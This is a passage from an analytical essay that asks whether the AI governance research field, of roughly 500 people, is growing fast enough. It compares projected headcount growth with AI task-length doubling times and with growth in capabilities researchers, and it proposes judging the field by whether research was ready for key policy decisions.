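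The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Several estimates from 2026 are close to four months. The table shows what happens if all these trends continue.

| Years after the 2025 count | People, at 30% a year | People, adding 65 a year | Task length, doubling every 7 months | Task length, doubling every 4 months |
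|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 565 | 3 times as long | 8 times as long |
| 2 | 845 | 630 | 11 times as long | 64 times as long |
| 3 | 1,100 | 695 | 35 times as long | 512 times as long |

The field looks hopelessly slow in the table, as any profession would. To keep up with a four-month doubling time, it would have to grow eightfold every year, reaching 256,000 people after three years. No group of human experts grows that fast, including groups that do their jobs well. The comparison illustrates the pacing problem vividly, but it doesn't show whether the field is growing fast enough.

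It also compares quantities that have no fixed relation to each other. A system that can complete a two-hour task isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that can manage an hour, and it doesn't need twice as many rules. A law that requires an audit before release can apply to both. The measurements of task length are also based mainly on software tasks, and they usually give the length at which a system succeeds half the time, a success rate far too low for many jobs. METR, which makes the best-known measurements, warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

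The number of researchers is also a poor guide to how much useful research they do. If Flynn was right that a few people can make work possible for hundreds of others, one exceptional recruit could matter more than a year of ordinary growth. If supervisors are scarce, a field could double its staff but produce much less than twice as much good work. AI may also make each researcher more productive, which would further weaken the link between headcount and output.

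The growth of the AI industry's own research staff is a fairer comparison, because both figures count people. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that the number of researchers who make AI more capable is growing by 30–40% a year. If the governance field grew by 30% a year, the ratio of governance workers to these capabilities researchers would stay the same at the low end of that estimate and fall by about 20% over three years at the high end. By this measure, the governance field is keeping up or slowly losing ground, though the estimate for capabilities researchers is rough.

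Nobody knows how many people would be enough. In the same discussion, one participant gave two extreme examples, the Apollo programme, which took around 400,000 workers, and the law of gravitation, which Newton worked out alone. Using figures from ChatGPT, the participant also listed projects that seemed closer to AI safety, such as the Human Genome Project, with around 3,000 researchers. On that basis, a few thousand talented and focused people might be enough. At 30% growth a year, 500 people would become 3,000 in just under seven years, or by about 2032. But mapping the genome was a well-defined task that researchers could divide among themselves, unlike much of AI strategy. Another participant argued that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many.

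The growth rate also matters much more for some deadlines than for others. If the deadline is a year away, 30% growth adds 150 people to a field of 500, but most of them would still be learning the subject when the deadline arrived, so what the existing 500 choose to work on would matter far more. If the deadline is 2047, the same rate would produce a field of about 160,000 people. That number is implausible, but even much slower growth would have plenty of time to enlarge the field. Faster hiring makes the biggest difference if the deadline falls in between, perhaps in the early or middle 2030s, because people recruited now would have time to gain the experience needed to write policies, and governments would still have time to adopt them.

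Growth can also be sudden. According to La Nación, Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety in 2026. They aren't strategy researchers, but the group is at least as large as the whole strategy field on the estimate above. The totals could change just as abruptly if a government created an AI agency, a foundation doubled its grants or the field lost a major funder.

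A better test would be to list the major decisions that governments and companies have made about AI, and check whether usable research was ready for each one. The European Union's compute threshold would count as a success, because researchers had proposed a similar one five months before negotiators needed it. The gap in the AI Act for tests before release looks like a failure. Trahan's bill would belong in a third category, where a proposal was ready but didn't have the votes. Hiring more researchers would be a good remedy if most failures were like the gap in the AI Act, but the money would do more good in advocacy if most were like Trahan's bill.
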